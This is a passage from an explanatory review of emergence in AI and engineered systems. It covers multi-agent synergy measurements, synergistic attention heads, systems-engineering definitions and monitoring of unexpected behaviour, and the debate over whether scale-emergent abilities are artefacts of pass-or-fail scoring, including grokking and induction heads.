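| Groups with significant synergy between pairs | 37% | 44% | 18% |
| Three agents predict the group's next error | No | No | Yes |
| Consistent differences between agents | Fewest groups | More groups | Most groups |

Riedl concludes that all three kinds of group have the capacity for emergence, but only the theory-of-mind prompt produced agents with distinct roles and a shared direction. Three agents generally predicted the group's error no better than the best pair among them, so this coordination seems to depend on alignment between pairs. The prompt also included an instruction to complement the group, which makes the agents' complementary roles less surprising.

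The evidence for synergy is weaker than some of the p-values suggest. Only about 3.5% of individual groups passed the practical test at the 5% level, no more than would be expected by chance, so the result depends on pooling hundreds of groups. In the test on pairs, stable habits could also look like coordination. The outcome in that test is two agents' future states taken together, and Riedl's redundancy measures show synergy for such an outcome even when two independent parts simply repeat themselves.

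Riedl tried to rule this out with a baseline of simulated agents that each searched mechanically without coordinating. When Riedl sorted the guesses into three bins instead of two, only the theory-of-mind groups showed synergy beyond this baseline (p = 0.025). With a simpler correction for trends over time, the plain and persona groups passed the test and the theory-of-mind groups failed it. Riedl has good reason to prefer the stricter baseline, but the result depends so much on the choice of correction that it needs repeating.

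Riedl also examined whether synergy helps groups succeed. Groups that fail keep playing and so have longer to develop coordination, which could make synergy look harmful. To avoid this, Riedl measured synergy and redundancy over the first ten rounds only. Neither predicted success on its own, but their interaction did (coefficient 0.24, p = 0.014). Riedl suggests that redundancy reflects a shared goal and synergy reflects complementary contributions. On this account, agents that share a goal but act identically overshoot the target together, while agents that act differently without a shared goal do not stay near it. The finding is a correlation from a single task. A further test of whether the theory-of-mind prompt improved success by increasing synergy narrowly missed significance (p = 0.053).

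The experiment gave broadly similar results with three other large models, which solved between 51% and 75% of games depending on the model and prompt. The much smaller Llama 3.1 8B solved at most 14% and mostly swung between too high and too low. Agents running Alibaba's Qwen3 could reason endlessly about what the others might be doing, so Riedl had to tell them to repeat their last guess if they kept reconsidering.

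### Attention heads and human partners

*A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning* (Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues, 2026) applies the same method inside individual models, to attention heads, the components that carry information between positions in a text. The researchers gave several language models prompts that ranged from correcting grammar to writing a comforting dialogue. They recorded the strength of each head's output over 100 generated tokens and calculated synergy and redundancy for every pair of heads. Interactions were mostly synergistic in the middle layers and mostly redundant in the early and late ones. In copies of Pythia-1B saved during training, this pattern was absent at first and developed gradually.

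The synergistic heads also seem to matter more. Switching off the most synergistic heads first changed the models' output more than switching heads off at random. Adding noise to the most synergistic quarter lowered mathematics scores more than adding it to random or redundant heads. In a small mathematics model, reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, worked better on the more synergistic half of the heads than on the redundant half or a random one. The choice of heads made no such difference when the model was trained on worked solutions.

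Because the synergistic heads cluster in the middle layers, these comparisons do not fully separate the effect of synergy from that of position. The method also reduces each head's output to a single number. It covers only pairs of heads, so it would miss synergy that requires three or more.

Riedl and Rosas extend the idea to people who work with AI. In an experiment by Riedl and Weidmann, people answered questions alone and then with an AI system, and they improved even on questions that the AI could not solve by itself. Riedl and Rosas take this as evidence of synergy, since the AI had no correct answer to pass on. They would still call it synergy if the AI had only prompted people to use something they already knew, because that knowledge affected the answer only through the interaction. This reasoning makes the category broad, since an ability that a model shows only when the prompt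 contains solved examples would also belong to the model and the prompt together.

### Choosing the outcome and judging harm

Riedl and Rosas's criterion needs no pass mark, but the researcher must choose an outcome, and the result can change with that choice. They are therefore only partly right to argue that their criterion, unlike Wei and colleagues' definition, does not depend on how one scores performance. For example, two independent bits are entirely synergistic if the outcome is their exclusive-or, but not at all if the outcome is the first bit. Similarly, a group of agents could show synergy about whether a job gets finished and none about how much money the group spends.

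Whether a researcher finds emergence also depends on how they divide the system into parts. If they treat both bits as one part, there can be no synergy between parts, and Rosas and colleagues say that emergence in their theory is always relative to such a division. Researchers also choose the time step and the number of bins, and the number of bins affected Riedl's results. Riedl and Rosas ask researchers to report these choices and try alternatives, which helps others judge whether a finding depends on one convenient setting.

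The criterion gives a yes or no answer, but the quantity it tests varies by degree. In the parity example, the score rises smoothly from 0 to 1 bit as the chance that parity carries over rises from 50% to 100%. Real data rarely give a score of exactly zero, because small samples make synergy look larger than it is. Researchers therefore compare a result with those from shuffled data and treat it as above zero only if it is higher. To compare different systems, Riedl and Rosas recommend expressing synergy as a share of the total information or of the uncertainty in the outcome, since a system with a more varied outcome can otherwise seem more synergistic.

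Even a perfect measure of synergy would not show whether a behaviour is harmful. A vault that opens only with two officers' keys is synergistic by design, and so is an attack that two agents can carry out only by combining what each knows. Harm can also come from redundancy. In the San Francisco blackout, many cars reacted to the same outage in the same way, so an observer could infer a good deal about the others from one waiting car. The practical score repeatedly subtracts this kind of shared information, so it could be negative for such an event however serious the consequences were.

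## Emergence as whole-system behaviour, wanted or unwanted

Systems engineers plan how the parts of a large system, such as an aircraft or a power grid, will work together. They build systems for their emergent behaviour, which no part has alone. An aircraft can fly, for example, but its wings, engines and control system cannot fly on their own. The assembled aircraft can also stall, which is usually unwanted. Engineers therefore try to produce the whole-system behaviour that people want and prevent the rest, so they need a way to tell the two apart.

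### A definition that leaves out the observer

Kopetz, Bondavalli and colleagues (2016), in *Emergence in Cyber-Physical Systems-of-Systems (CPSoSs)*, study systems made by connecting independent machines that sense and act on the physical world, such as a robotaxi fleet. They call a phenomenon of the whole system emergent if and only if it is of a new kind compared with anything the system's parts have or do in isolation. It is of a new kind if explaining it takes concepts that do not apply to the isolated parts. They call every other phenomenon of the whole system "resultant". A car's weight is resultant because it is the sum of its parts' weights, while a traffic jam is emergent because one car on an empty road cannot form one.

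This definition excludes behaviour that a single part already shows, even when the combined amount is unexpected. In Broad's example, two taps running together deliver less water than the sum of what each delivers alone. The combined flow is still resultant rather than emergent, because a single tap also produces a flow. Adding the two separate figures would overestimate the combined flow, so testers need whole-system tests to detect unexpected amounts as well as new kinds of behaviour.

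Kopetz and colleagues deliberately leave surprise out of their definition of emergence. If emergence depended on surprise, two people who knew different things about the same system would disagree about whether its behaviour was emergent, and both would be right. A behaviour also remains emergent after someone has explained it, as their main example illustrates.

### Two processes that halt each other

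When computers began to run several programs at once, they occasionally halted permanently, even though each program ran without fault on its own. Engineers fully explained the problem around 1970 and called it deadlock.

Kopetz and colleagues illustrate it with a system for reserving seats. A reservation needs access to both the money and the seats, and a lock on each lets in only one process at a time. Each lock is a counter that starts at 1. A process that finds the counter at 1 sets it to 0, goes ahead, and sets it back to 1 when finished. Any process that finds the counter at 0 waits. Type A processes take the money lock and then the seat lock, while type B processes take them in the opposite order.

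Any number of type A processes can run together. The first one to take the money lock finds the seat lock free, because all the others are still waiting for the money lock. It finishes, and the next one starts. Type B processes also run together without trouble. But a mixture of the two can go wrong:

| Step | Event | Money lock | Seat lock |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | Both locks are free | 1 | 1 |
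| 1 | A takes the money lock | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | B takes the seat lock | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | A waits for the seat lock | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | B waits for the money lock | 0 | 0 |

Each process is waiting for a lock that the other will release only after finishing, so both wait forever. No hardware has failed, and testing either type of process alone would reveal nothing wrong.

The halt also depends on timing. If A takes both locks before B starts, both processes finish normally. If the order that causes the halt came up once in 10,000 runs, a test of 1,000 runs would miss it about 90% of the time. Kopetz and colleagues add that when two processes try to take the same lock at exactly the same moment, nobody can predict which will get it, even in theory. But this deadlock cannot happen if every process takes the locks in the same order.

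One can quibble with the claim that halting forever is new at the level of the whole system, since a single badly written program can also hang. The circular wait is a better candidate because it requires at least two processes.

Kopetz and colleagues expect emergent behaviour wherever the parts produce a state of the whole that then constrains the parts. In the reservation system, the processes set the locks, and the locks determine which processes can proceed. In another of their examples, one serious fault in an industrial plant sets off a burst of alarm messages, which slow down because they share a channel of limited capacity. Senders that receive no acknowledgement in time resend their messages, which slows the channel further and may make it collapse.

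Such a loop can also run through the physical surroundings, as when a driver brakes because the car ahead has slowed. Kopetz and colleagues warn about "hidden channels", influences of this sort that the designers did not know about or did not model. The robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout affected each other by physically blocking one another, whether or not their software exchanged any messages.

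### Sorting emergent behaviour into four cells

Kopetz and colleagues then sort emergent behaviour by whether it helps or harms the system's mission and whether anyone expected it. Examples of each combination are easy to find in AI. The Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* describes a swarm of drones that could become more reliable as a whole even as each drone became less predictable. GPT-3's ability to reason better by writing out its steps was an unexpected benefit, which people discovered only months after the model's release.

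*Increasingly-Autonomous CPS* (Hugues and Cancila, 2022) gives an example of a harm that designers can expect. A robot has to carry an object through a building without a map and recognise the recipient. Its navigation software may drain the battery before the robot arrives, or overload the processor so that calculations finish late and cause errors in other subsystems.

| Type of emergent behaviour | How Kopetz and colleagues regard it | AI example | Action |
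|---|---|---|---|
| Expected and beneficial | The normal case, produced by deliberate design | A drone swarm that is more reliable than its members | Confirm that it occurs under realistic conditions |
| Unexpected and beneficial | A positive surprise | GPT-3's step-by-step reasoning | Learn when it works, and repeat earlier tests that did not use it |
| Expected and detrimental | Avoidable with proper design rules | Robot software that overloads a shared processor | Limit each program's use, and test the programs together |
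| Unexpected and detrimental | The problem case | The backlog of robotaxi requests in San Francisco | Detect it early, limit the harm, and find the cause |

A welcome surprise still calls for action, because earlier tests, including those of dangerous skills, may have underestimated the system.

A behaviour can move from one cell to another and still be emergent. Deadlock was once unexpected and detrimental, but computing students now learn several ways to prevent it. Kopetz and colleagues say good design should aim to turn unexpected harms into expected ones that engineers can prevent or reduce. The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, an online reference work for the profession, recommends building several systems of the same type, observing them in use and recording which designs led to which behaviour. This is slow, and harmful if the first failure is serious. *Systemic Risks of Interacting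 AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) instead uses scenarios, one about a smart electricity grid and one about social welfare, to identify risks from interacting AI agents in advance.

Engineers learn less when they cannot see inside the components. Kopetz and colleagues note that most large systems include older or off-the-shelf parts that the builders know very little about. A language model that a company rents from another developer is one such part.

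The division into expected and unexpected behaviour also doesn't fit every case. The Gaudí project (2025), which publishes material on systems engineering, adds a middle category for behaviour that designers foresaw but underestimated. The San Francisco backlog fits this category better than those in the table above, because Waymo knew about the requests but not how many would come at once. Developers who have underestimated a behaviour need to test at larger scales, while those who haven't thought of it need to search more widely.

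The other distinction depends on whose interests count. Ferris (2017), in *Emergence as a Subject of Research, Research Methods, and Engineering Knowledge*, argues against building harm into the definition of emergence, because one party may want an outcome that another party in the same system does not. For example, navigation apps might send thousands of drivers down a quiet street to avoid a jam, which saves the drivers time but increases traffic for the residents. Axelsson (2022), in *What Systems Engineers Should Know About Emergence*, advises engineers to ask which stakeholders benefit from a behaviour. Kopetz and colleagues instead judge benefit by the system's overall mission, which could leave out the residents' interests.

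### Watching for the problem case

Design rules cannot prevent a behaviour that nobody has thought of. For safety-critical systems, Kopetz and colleagues propose an independent monitor that continually compares the system's actual state with its intended state. The monitor does not rely on knowledge of how the system works. Because emergent behaviour takes time to develop, the monitor may detect the first signs early enough to return the system to normal or put it in a safe state.

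Kopetz and colleagues apply this to the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when the Dow Jones index of American shares lost about 1,000 points in four and a half minutes. Human traders and trading programs were reacting to prices that their own trades had moved. Investigators could not reconstruct the exact sequence of events because nobody had a detailed record of it. Kopetz and colleagues argue that a monitor with no knowledge of the trading programs could have prevented the crash by halting trade within a millisecond of seeing abnormal values. This is plausible, but they did not test it.

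A monitor also needs a safe state to switch the system to. Halting trading works for a stock market because trades can be delayed. Stopping is often safe for a single car, but in San Francisco the stopped cars blocked the ambulance and the firefighters. Engineers have to design a different safe state for a fleet in advance, such as leaving the road in an orderly way.

The monitor must also measure the right thing. Hugues and Cancila describe the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, where a relief valve received a command to close but stayed open. The control panel displayed the command, not the valve's position, so the operators made wrong decisions. A monitor for AI agents would have the same flaw if it recorded that an agent had cancelled a payment without checking whether the payment had stopped. Hugues and Cancila also point out that a detector is one more part of the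 system. If it raises a false alarm, the system may overreact to a nonexistent attack, which is a new emergent behaviour.

### Types of emergence, and two meanings of "strong"

How much emergent behaviour engineers can predict depends partly on how the whole system affects its parts. *Types and Forms of Emergence* (Fromm, 2005) classifies emergence by the feedback involved and assigns each type a degree of predictability.

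| Type | Feedback | Examples | Predictability |
|---|---|---|---|
| I, simple | None from the whole to the parts | The function of a clock, the pressure of a gas | Predictable |
| II, weak | From the whole to the parts, either damping or amplifying | A flock of birds (damping), a fad (amplifying) | In principle, but not in every detail |
| III, multiple | Several loops, often with learning or adaptation | Stock markets, ecosystems | Chaotic or not predictable |
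| IV, strong | Between different evolving systems | Life, culture | Not predictable even in principle |

These types can help a tester choose a method. Engineers can calculate much of what a Type I system will do, but they need to simulate or run a Type II system. For a Type III system, even a good simulation may give only a range of possible outcomes. A group of AI agents that learn from one another would belong to Type III, and earlier test results might no longer apply to it.

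Fromm's case for Type IV is less convincing. Proteins are chains of amino acids, which come in 20 kinds, so a chain of 100 has 20^100 possible sequences, or about 10^130. Fromm compares such numbers with 10^120, a rough estimate of how many bits all the matter in the universe has processed, and concludes that the laws of physics cannot determine the forms of life. But this shows only that nobody could check every sequence, which is not what philosophers mean by strong emergence.

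Engineers often use the word "strong" differently again. The Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge follows the complexity researcher Scott Page, who distinguishes three kinds of emergence:

- Simple emergence occurs in orderly systems and is predictable, as when wings, engines and controls together produce controlled flight.
- Weak emergence is behaviour of a complex system that the designers expect and want, or at least allow for, although they cannot predict its exact amount from the components.
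- Strong emergence is behaviour that nobody expected and that people first observe in a simulation, in a test or in actual use.

An example of strong emergence is the 2003 blackout in the United States and Canada, in which one shutdown led to another across the grid.

This usage conflicts with the philosophers'. Bedau gives the R pentomino from the Game of Life as an example of weak emergence, but in Page's sense it is strongly emergent for someone who first saw its outcome in a simulation and had not expected it. Engineers also disagree among themselves. A talk at INCOSE, the professional society for systems engineers, reserved "strong" for behaviour that even experts with error-free models could not predict, which would exclude the R pentomino.

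Saying that a fleet of cars "showed strong emergence" could therefore mean either that its developer overlooked something or that no amount of knowledge about the cars would have been enough to predict the fleet's behaviour. For engineers who mean the first, "unexpected" would be a clearer word.

### Treating undesirable emergence as a risk

After classing a behaviour as undesirable, engineers still have to decide what to do about it. In *Defining and addressing the risk of undesirable emergent properties*, Ferreira, Faezipour and Corley (2013) observe that engineers developing complex systems do not always assess whether such properties could arise. They argue that because these properties can cause harm, engineers must evaluate and manage them as risks throughout the system's life. They also discuss a taxonomy for characterising emergent properties. Under this approach, before any traffic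 jam occurred, a team would consider how likely one was, what it could cause and how to respond.

Kaloudi and Li (2021), in *Comparison of risk analysis approaches for analyzing emergent misbehavior in autonomous systems*, cite that work and divide emergent risks by intent. Unintentional risks concern safety and arise from failures, human error or normal use. For example, London's Millennium Footbridge had to close because its designers had not anticipated the sideways forces from people walking across it. Intentional risks concern security, as in a denial-of-service attack, where no single hijacked computer sends enough traffic to do much damage but many together can shut down a website.

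Emergent risks are hard to manage because a team can assess only the risks it has thought of. To address this, Kaloudi and Li propose a procedure for generating scenarios. Analysts describe the system, look for factors that tend to produce emergent risks, such as amplifying feedback or shrinking safety margins, and then ask what would happen if conditions changed. In their example, an attacker feeds false data to several sensors in a drone swarm. The swarm's estimate of its own state becomes wrong, and it sends the wrong commands to the drones.

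They also compared four existing methods of risk analysis. Two of their criteria were whether a method can deal with uncertainty and whether it covers complex interactions between components:

| Method | Uncertainty | Interactions |
|---|---|---|
| STPA-SafeSec, which examines how control of a system can fail | No | Yes |
| FMVEA, which lists the ways each component can fail or be attacked | No | No |
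| Bayesian belief networks, which link causes and effects by probabilities | Yes | No |
| Aven's unified framework, which uses trees of events and attacks | Yes | No |

No method met both criteria, and Kaloudi and Li suggest that engineers may need a new method. Their comparison is qualitative and based on one hypothetical case, but it gives a practical reason to combine methods. A team could use STPA-SafeSec to find dangerous interactions and another method to estimate how likely they are.

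Kaloudi and Li limit their analysis to Fromm's first two types of emergence, which are predictable at least in principle. But they also warn of networks of hijacked computers that use AI to learn and adapt, with feedback across several levels. Such networks fit Type III, so the analysis leaves out some of the attacks that worry them most.

### Emergent or just unexpected

John Rushby, a computer scientist who specialises in proving that critical systems are correct, doubts that emergence adds much to the study of failures. In *On Emergent Misbehavior*, he asks whether such failures are "Emergent or just unexpected?" and answers, "Probably the latter". He thinks they all result from ignorance of the requirements, of what each component can do or of how the components interact. On this view, a behaviour stops being emergent and becomes resultant once someone can explain it.

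Some engineers do define emergence in terms of surprise. Mogul (2006), in *Emergent (mis)behavior vs. complex software systems*, applies the term to unexpected behaviour that is hard to predict from a system's components. Rushby's objection is strongest against this usage, because "emergent" then adds little to "unexpected".

Rushby also explains how a system can fail even when engineers have proved that its parts work together correctly. Write A‖B for components A and B running together, and ⊢ for "guarantee". Engineers may have proved that

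A‖B ⊢ P and A‖C ⊢ Q,

where P and Q are properties they want. It does not follow that A‖B‖C ⊢ P, because C may interfere with A and B. In the San Francisco case, let A be one robotaxi, B the remote staff and C the rest of the fleet. A car and the staff can guarantee a prompt answer at a dark signal when no other car is asking. With hundreds of other cars in the queue, the guarantee fails, even if every car and every member of staff does exactly what the designers intended. Rushby gives this kind of interference as the reason why the American aviation regulator certifies only complete aircraft and engines.

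Kopetz and colleagues can accept all of this and still call the failure emergent, because their definition does not depend on what anyone knows. This makes it more convenient for testing. Engineers have understood deadlock for half a century, but they still have to check each new system for it, and they cannot find it by testing single processes.

Rushby also concedes that in sufficiently complicated systems it may be useful to treat these failures as different in kind, partly because the property that engineers forgot to check may need words that do not apply to the components. "Collision", for example, does not apply to a brake or a steering column. The specification of the brakes will not include a requirement to avoid collisions, so someone has to write it for the whole car. This is close to what Kopetz and colleagues mean by a new kind.

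### Whether every working machine qualifies

Another objection is that the engineers' definition is too broad. Fromm counts the function of any machine as Type I emergence, so a clock that tells the time would qualify. According to the Systems Engineering Body of Knowledge, some practitioners avoid this by using "emergence" only for unexpected behaviour and calling the rest "synergy" (not in the information theorists' sense) or "system level behaviour".

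Ferris accepts this broad definition, arguing that the purpose of all engineering is to achieve effects that the components do not have separately. A definition that excluded working machines would therefore leave out what engineers are trying to make. Restricting emergence to surprises would also make the label depend on when a system was built. The first system to show an effect would be emergent, but an identical second one would not, because its builder should have expected the effect by then.

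Axelsson prefers to ask how emergent a phenomenon is, based on how hard it is to derive from the system's parts. The answer depends on the analyst's knowledge and computing power, so it can change as an organisation learns. Axelsson also thinks engineers should first identify which behaviours of the whole system matter to its success. Whether these count as emergent mainly affects how hard they will be to deal with.

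That reply largely answers the objection, but it also means that the label can't be used to set priorities for testing. A ripple in traffic may be harmless even if it takes a long simulation to predict, while an easily explained deadlock could stop an emergency dispatch system.

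## Whether pass-or-fail scoring creates the jumps

Researchers disagree about whether scale-emergent abilities reflect abrupt changes in the models. GPT-3's addition score, for example, jumped between two model sizes. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from marking each answer simply right or wrong, while the models improve gradually.

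### From smooth progress to a steep curve

Suppose that, as in the scaling laws, a model's loss on each token is (N/c)^α, where N is the number of parameters, c is a positive constant and α is negative. Loss then falls smoothly as models grow. Since loss is −ln p, where p is the probability of the correct token, p equals e^(−loss) and rises smoothly too.

Now suppose that the answer has L tokens and the researcher gives a mark only if all of them are correct, a metric known as exact match. If errors on different tokens are independent, the probability of a mark is p^L. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real errors are not independent and use the formula as an approximation. For an answer of ten tokens it gives:

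| Probability that each token is correct | Expected number of wrong tokens | Answers that earn a mark |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 0.1 | 90% |

Raising per-token accuracy from 0.50 to 0.80 on a ten-token answer removes three of the five expected errors but adds only 11 points to the exact-match score. Raising it from 0.80 to 0.99 removes fewer than two errors but adds 80 points. A researcher who counted wrong tokens would see steady progress, but one who used exact match would see almost no progress and then a steep climb.

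Small tests make the early part of the curve look flatter than it is. If each token in a ten-token answer has a 0.50 chance of being correct, the whole answer is right one time in 1,024, so a test of 100 questions would show no successes about 91% of the time. Wide gaps between model sizes add to the effect. The two largest GPT-3 models that Schaeffer and colleagues could use differed 26-fold in size.

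Multiple-choice exams can produce a jump even though the answer is a single letter. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability, and 0 otherwise. With two options, the score changes from 0 to 1 when the correct option's probability rises from 0.49 to 0.51. The Brier score, which here is the squared difference between 1 and that probability, falls only from 0.26 to 0.24.

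### Arithmetic, benchmarks and images

Schaeffer and colleagues tested this explanation by having the GPT-3 models multiply pairs of two-digit numbers and add pairs of four-digit numbers, with two solved examples in each prompt. Under exact match, performance jumped on answers of four or five digits. When they rescored the same outputs by token edit distance, the number of token changes, additions or deletions needed to correct the answer, the improvement was smooth. With more test questions, even the smallest model scored above chance under exact match. Accuracy also fell roughly geometrically as answers grew longer, as p^L predicts.

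They next looked at BIG-Bench, a collection of at least 220 tasks from which many claims of emergence came. Of its 39 preferred metrics, at most five showed possible emergence. In a list of emergent abilities that Wei had annotated by hand, exact match and the multiple-choice score accounted for more than 92% of the cases. This figure doesn't measure how many of the jumps would disappear under a smoother score. The apparent jumps of Google's LaMDA models under the multiple-choice score did disappear under the Brier score. Chance may also have produced some cases, because 220 tasks, about 40 metrics and about 10 model families give about 88,000 combinations to search.

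"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" also describes experiments that created jumps in image models, where nobody had reported any. The researchers trained small networks to compress and reconstruct photographs, and the average error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they instead counted the photographs with an error below a fixed cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly. They produced a similar effect in networks that classify handwritten characters by counting a group of images as correct only if every image in it was classified correctly. These experiments show that scoring can create a jump, but not that it created every jump in language models.

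The paper therefore concludes only that some claimed abilities are mirages, and it explicitly does not rule out real ones. Schaeffer went further in *AI's Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), an article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, saying of artificial general intelligence that "if it emerges, we should be able to see it coming." This doesn't follow from the experiments, which showed smooth curves for abilities that large models already had. Predicting a new ability is harder because it requires choosing the right measure in advance and extrapolating from it.

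### Objections to the smoother scores

A smoother score, such as token edit distance, can measure the wrong thing. Berti and colleagues give the example of 4237 + 5487, which is 9724. The answer 2724 is off by 7,000, but its edit distance is only one token, the same as for 9725. The metric therefore gives credit for answers that look right, which may have little to do with skill at arithmetic.

Berti and colleagues also think some of the smoothness comes from how Schaeffer and colleagues drew their graphs. The graph with extra test questions plots accuracy on a logarithmic scale, which makes a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% look modest. In the BIG-Bench survey, the score for detecting a jump divides the total improvement by a typical step between neighbouring models. According to Berti and colleagues, Schaeffer and colleagues counted a jump only if this score was above 100. A task on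 which four models scored 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% would get only 8.5, though most people would call the last step a jump.

For some tasks, an answer is useful only if all of it is right. A password with one wrong character doesn't work, and a payment with one wrong digit in the account number may go to a stranger. Exact match is the natural way to score such tasks, and partial credit would be misleading. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that the best metric depends on what people want, and they knew of no studies of whether human judgement has thresholds of its own. This doesn't undermine their explanation of the curve, but if nine correct digits out of ten are worthless, the jump in usefulness is real, even when it comes only from multiplying the chances of getting each digit right.

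A jump that persists under a continuous score would be a stronger reply. Wei and colleagues reported sharp rises on a few tasks, including French-to-English translation, even with partial credit. Berti and colleagues cite a similar finding on French by the researcher Jacob Steinhardt, who used the BLEU metric. But a jump in BLEU is weak evidence here. BLEU compares runs of up to four words with a reference translation and takes the geometric mean of the match rates, so a translation with no matching run of four words scores zero. Simulations by Schaeffer and colleagues show that BLEU can turn smooth progress into a steep curve. The threshold that Du and colleagues found on MMLU is better evidence, because it persisted under the Brier score, which is continuous.

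### Sudden changes during training

If the loss itself changes abruptly, pass-or-fail scoring cannot be the cause. Researchers have seen this happen in individual networks during training. The best understood case is grokking, in which a network memorises its training examples and only much later suddenly starts to solve new ones.

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a small transformer, the type of network used in language models, to add two numbers and give the remainder after division by 113. For example, 100 and 50 give 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon answered the training pairs perfectly while failing on the others. After about 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on unseen pairs rose to nearly 100%. Its loss on those pairs also stayed high and then dropped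 sharply.

The researchers then worked out how the finished network does the sum. It treats each number as an angle, like an hour on a clock face with 113 hours. For the inputs a and b it computes sines and cosines of wa and wb, where w = 2πk/113 and k is a whole number. It combines them using the school identity

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

and the matching one for sines. For every possible answer c, it then calculates cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum when c is correct. The network does this for five values of k, called its key frequencies, and the five waves add up to a clear peak at the right answer. When Nanda and colleagues removed any one of these frequencies from the output, the loss rose significantly. When they removed everything except the five, it fell by 70%.

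They could now check saved copies of the network for early traces of this method. They measured how well each copy predicted unseen pairs using only the five key frequencies, and how much worse it did on its training pairs without those frequencies.

| Passes through the training data | Inside the network | Loss on unseen pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,400 | It memorises the training pairs and does not use the key frequencies | High |
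| 1,400 to 9,400 | The trigonometric method gradually takes over from memory | Still high |
| 9,400 to 14,000 | The memorised answers fade away | Drops suddenly |

Weight decay, a training rule that pushes parameters towards zero, seems to cause the last stage. The trigonometric method needs smaller parameters than the memorised answers do, so weight decay favours it. Without weight decay or a similar constraint, the networks never grokked.

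Nanda and colleagues conclude that grokking is gradual rather than sudden. Their experiment partly supports each side of the dispute. A continuous score on new problems jumped, which exact-match scoring does not explain, but another continuous measure had been improving for thousands of passes before the answers visibly changed.

That measure could not have served as a warning, because the researchers needed the finished network to identify the five frequencies. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on how models work internally, notes that researchers typically derive such measures from the completed mechanism, then apply them to earlier copies. Nanda and colleagues also say they have no general way to predict when the change will come.

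Language models change abruptly early in training, when they form induction heads. These are attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and raise the probability of whatever followed it. In a story about Mr and Mrs Dursley, they make "Dursley" more likely the next time "Mrs" appears. This usually improves predictions, but it made models worse at predicting the first mention of "Mrs Potter".

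Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, followed 34 models through training and measured how much lower their loss was on the 500th token of a text than on the 50th. This difference shows how well a model uses what it has already read, without pass-or-fail scoring. It was under 0.15 until the models had trained on about 2.5 billion tokens, then reached about 0.4 by 5 billion and stayed there. A difference of 0.4 means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, taking the geometric mean.

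Induction heads formed in the same period. Single-layer models, which normally cannot form them, improved little. When Olsson and colleagues altered the design so that one layer was enough, the improvement appeared in single-layer models too. In small models, switching off the heads removed much of the ability to learn from context. For large models the evidence is only correlational, and the researchers had as few as 15 saved copies to compare.

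### From training runs to model sizes

Grokking happens and induction heads form during training, while Wei and colleagues described differences between small and large models. The result that Olsson and colleagues measured settled at about 0.4 in models of many sizes. More recent experiments connect the two kinds of jump.

*Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (Baherwani, Chen and colleagues, 2026) studied Pythia, a set of open models with copies saved throughout training. It covered five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten models of each size that started from different random values. In one task, the prompt contained a sequence of numbers followed by most of the same sequence again, and the model had to supply the next number. The probability of the correct token stayed very small and then rose sharply between one saved copy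 and the next. All ten models at each of the two largest sizes learned the task, while some of the smaller ones never did. Larger models also tended to learn it earlier.

To find the cause, the researchers took a copy of the model from just before the jump and gave it the attention patterns of 16 heads from a copy just after. This change alone recovered most of the improvement, so the earlier copy apparently lacked little except the ability to attend to the right parts of the text. The result challenges Schaeffer and colleagues' argument, which assumes that the probability of each correct token changes smoothly. It also suggests how a jump during training can become a jump between model sizes. If training ends after a fixed number of steps, a larger model may have learned the pattern when a smaller one has not.

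Chance plays a part in this, as Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found with many small networks in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*. They also tested real language models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters, resetting the final layers and retraining each model 80 times with different random values. The training data mixed news text with questions in the style of MMLU. When the questions made up 10% of the mixture, the smaller model's runs split into two groups. One scored near zero because it did not answer in the required format, and the other scored at least 25%, the level expected from guessing. The larger model consistently scored around that level or above.

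The two groups remained distinct when Zhao and colleagues measured loss instead of accuracy (p < 0.001), and in some other mixtures, loss showed groups that were not visible in accuracy. The groups differed mostly in whether they had learned to answer a multiple-choice question at all. That is a modest skill, but the split shows that a single run can either acquire a skill or miss it.

Berti and colleagues report that Sun and Wang analysed two snapshots of a public leaderboard, with 1,186 and 4,569 models, and found no sharp transition with size on any of the 12 benchmarks. This is compatible with the results on individual runs, since models with different designs and training data would jump at different sizes, and pooling them would smooth out the jumps.

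A sudden change can still be predictable. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) found that, in a simplified transformer, the time before an induction head forms grows with the square of the input length. Doubling the length would make the wait about four times as long. Knowing this would help a developer decide when to test for the change.

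The dispute is now narrower than it was in 2023. Exact match and multiple-choice scoring explain many of the jumps people first called emergent, but they cannot explain changes that appear in the loss. The clearest examples of these come from models with at most 1.5 billion parameters, far smaller than those companies now sell. The argument is harder to apply to reasoning models, which developers train to work through long chains of intermediate steps. If every step had to be right, longer chains would make pass-or-fail curves steeper. But a model that checks its work can repair a wrong step, so p^L would underestimate its success.

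### Choosing scores for an assessment

A tester who relies on a binary score can miss early progress. In the ten-token example, a model with a 0.50 chance on each token would need to answer about 3,070 questions for a 95% chance of at least one fully correct answer. Checking every token in 100 answers gives 1,000 observations, which is plenty to show that the model gets about half the tokens right. A binary score can also exaggerate a small change. If an update raises the chance on each token from 0.90 to 0.95, the share of fully correct answers rises from 35% to 60%, and the model may seem to have gained a new ability.

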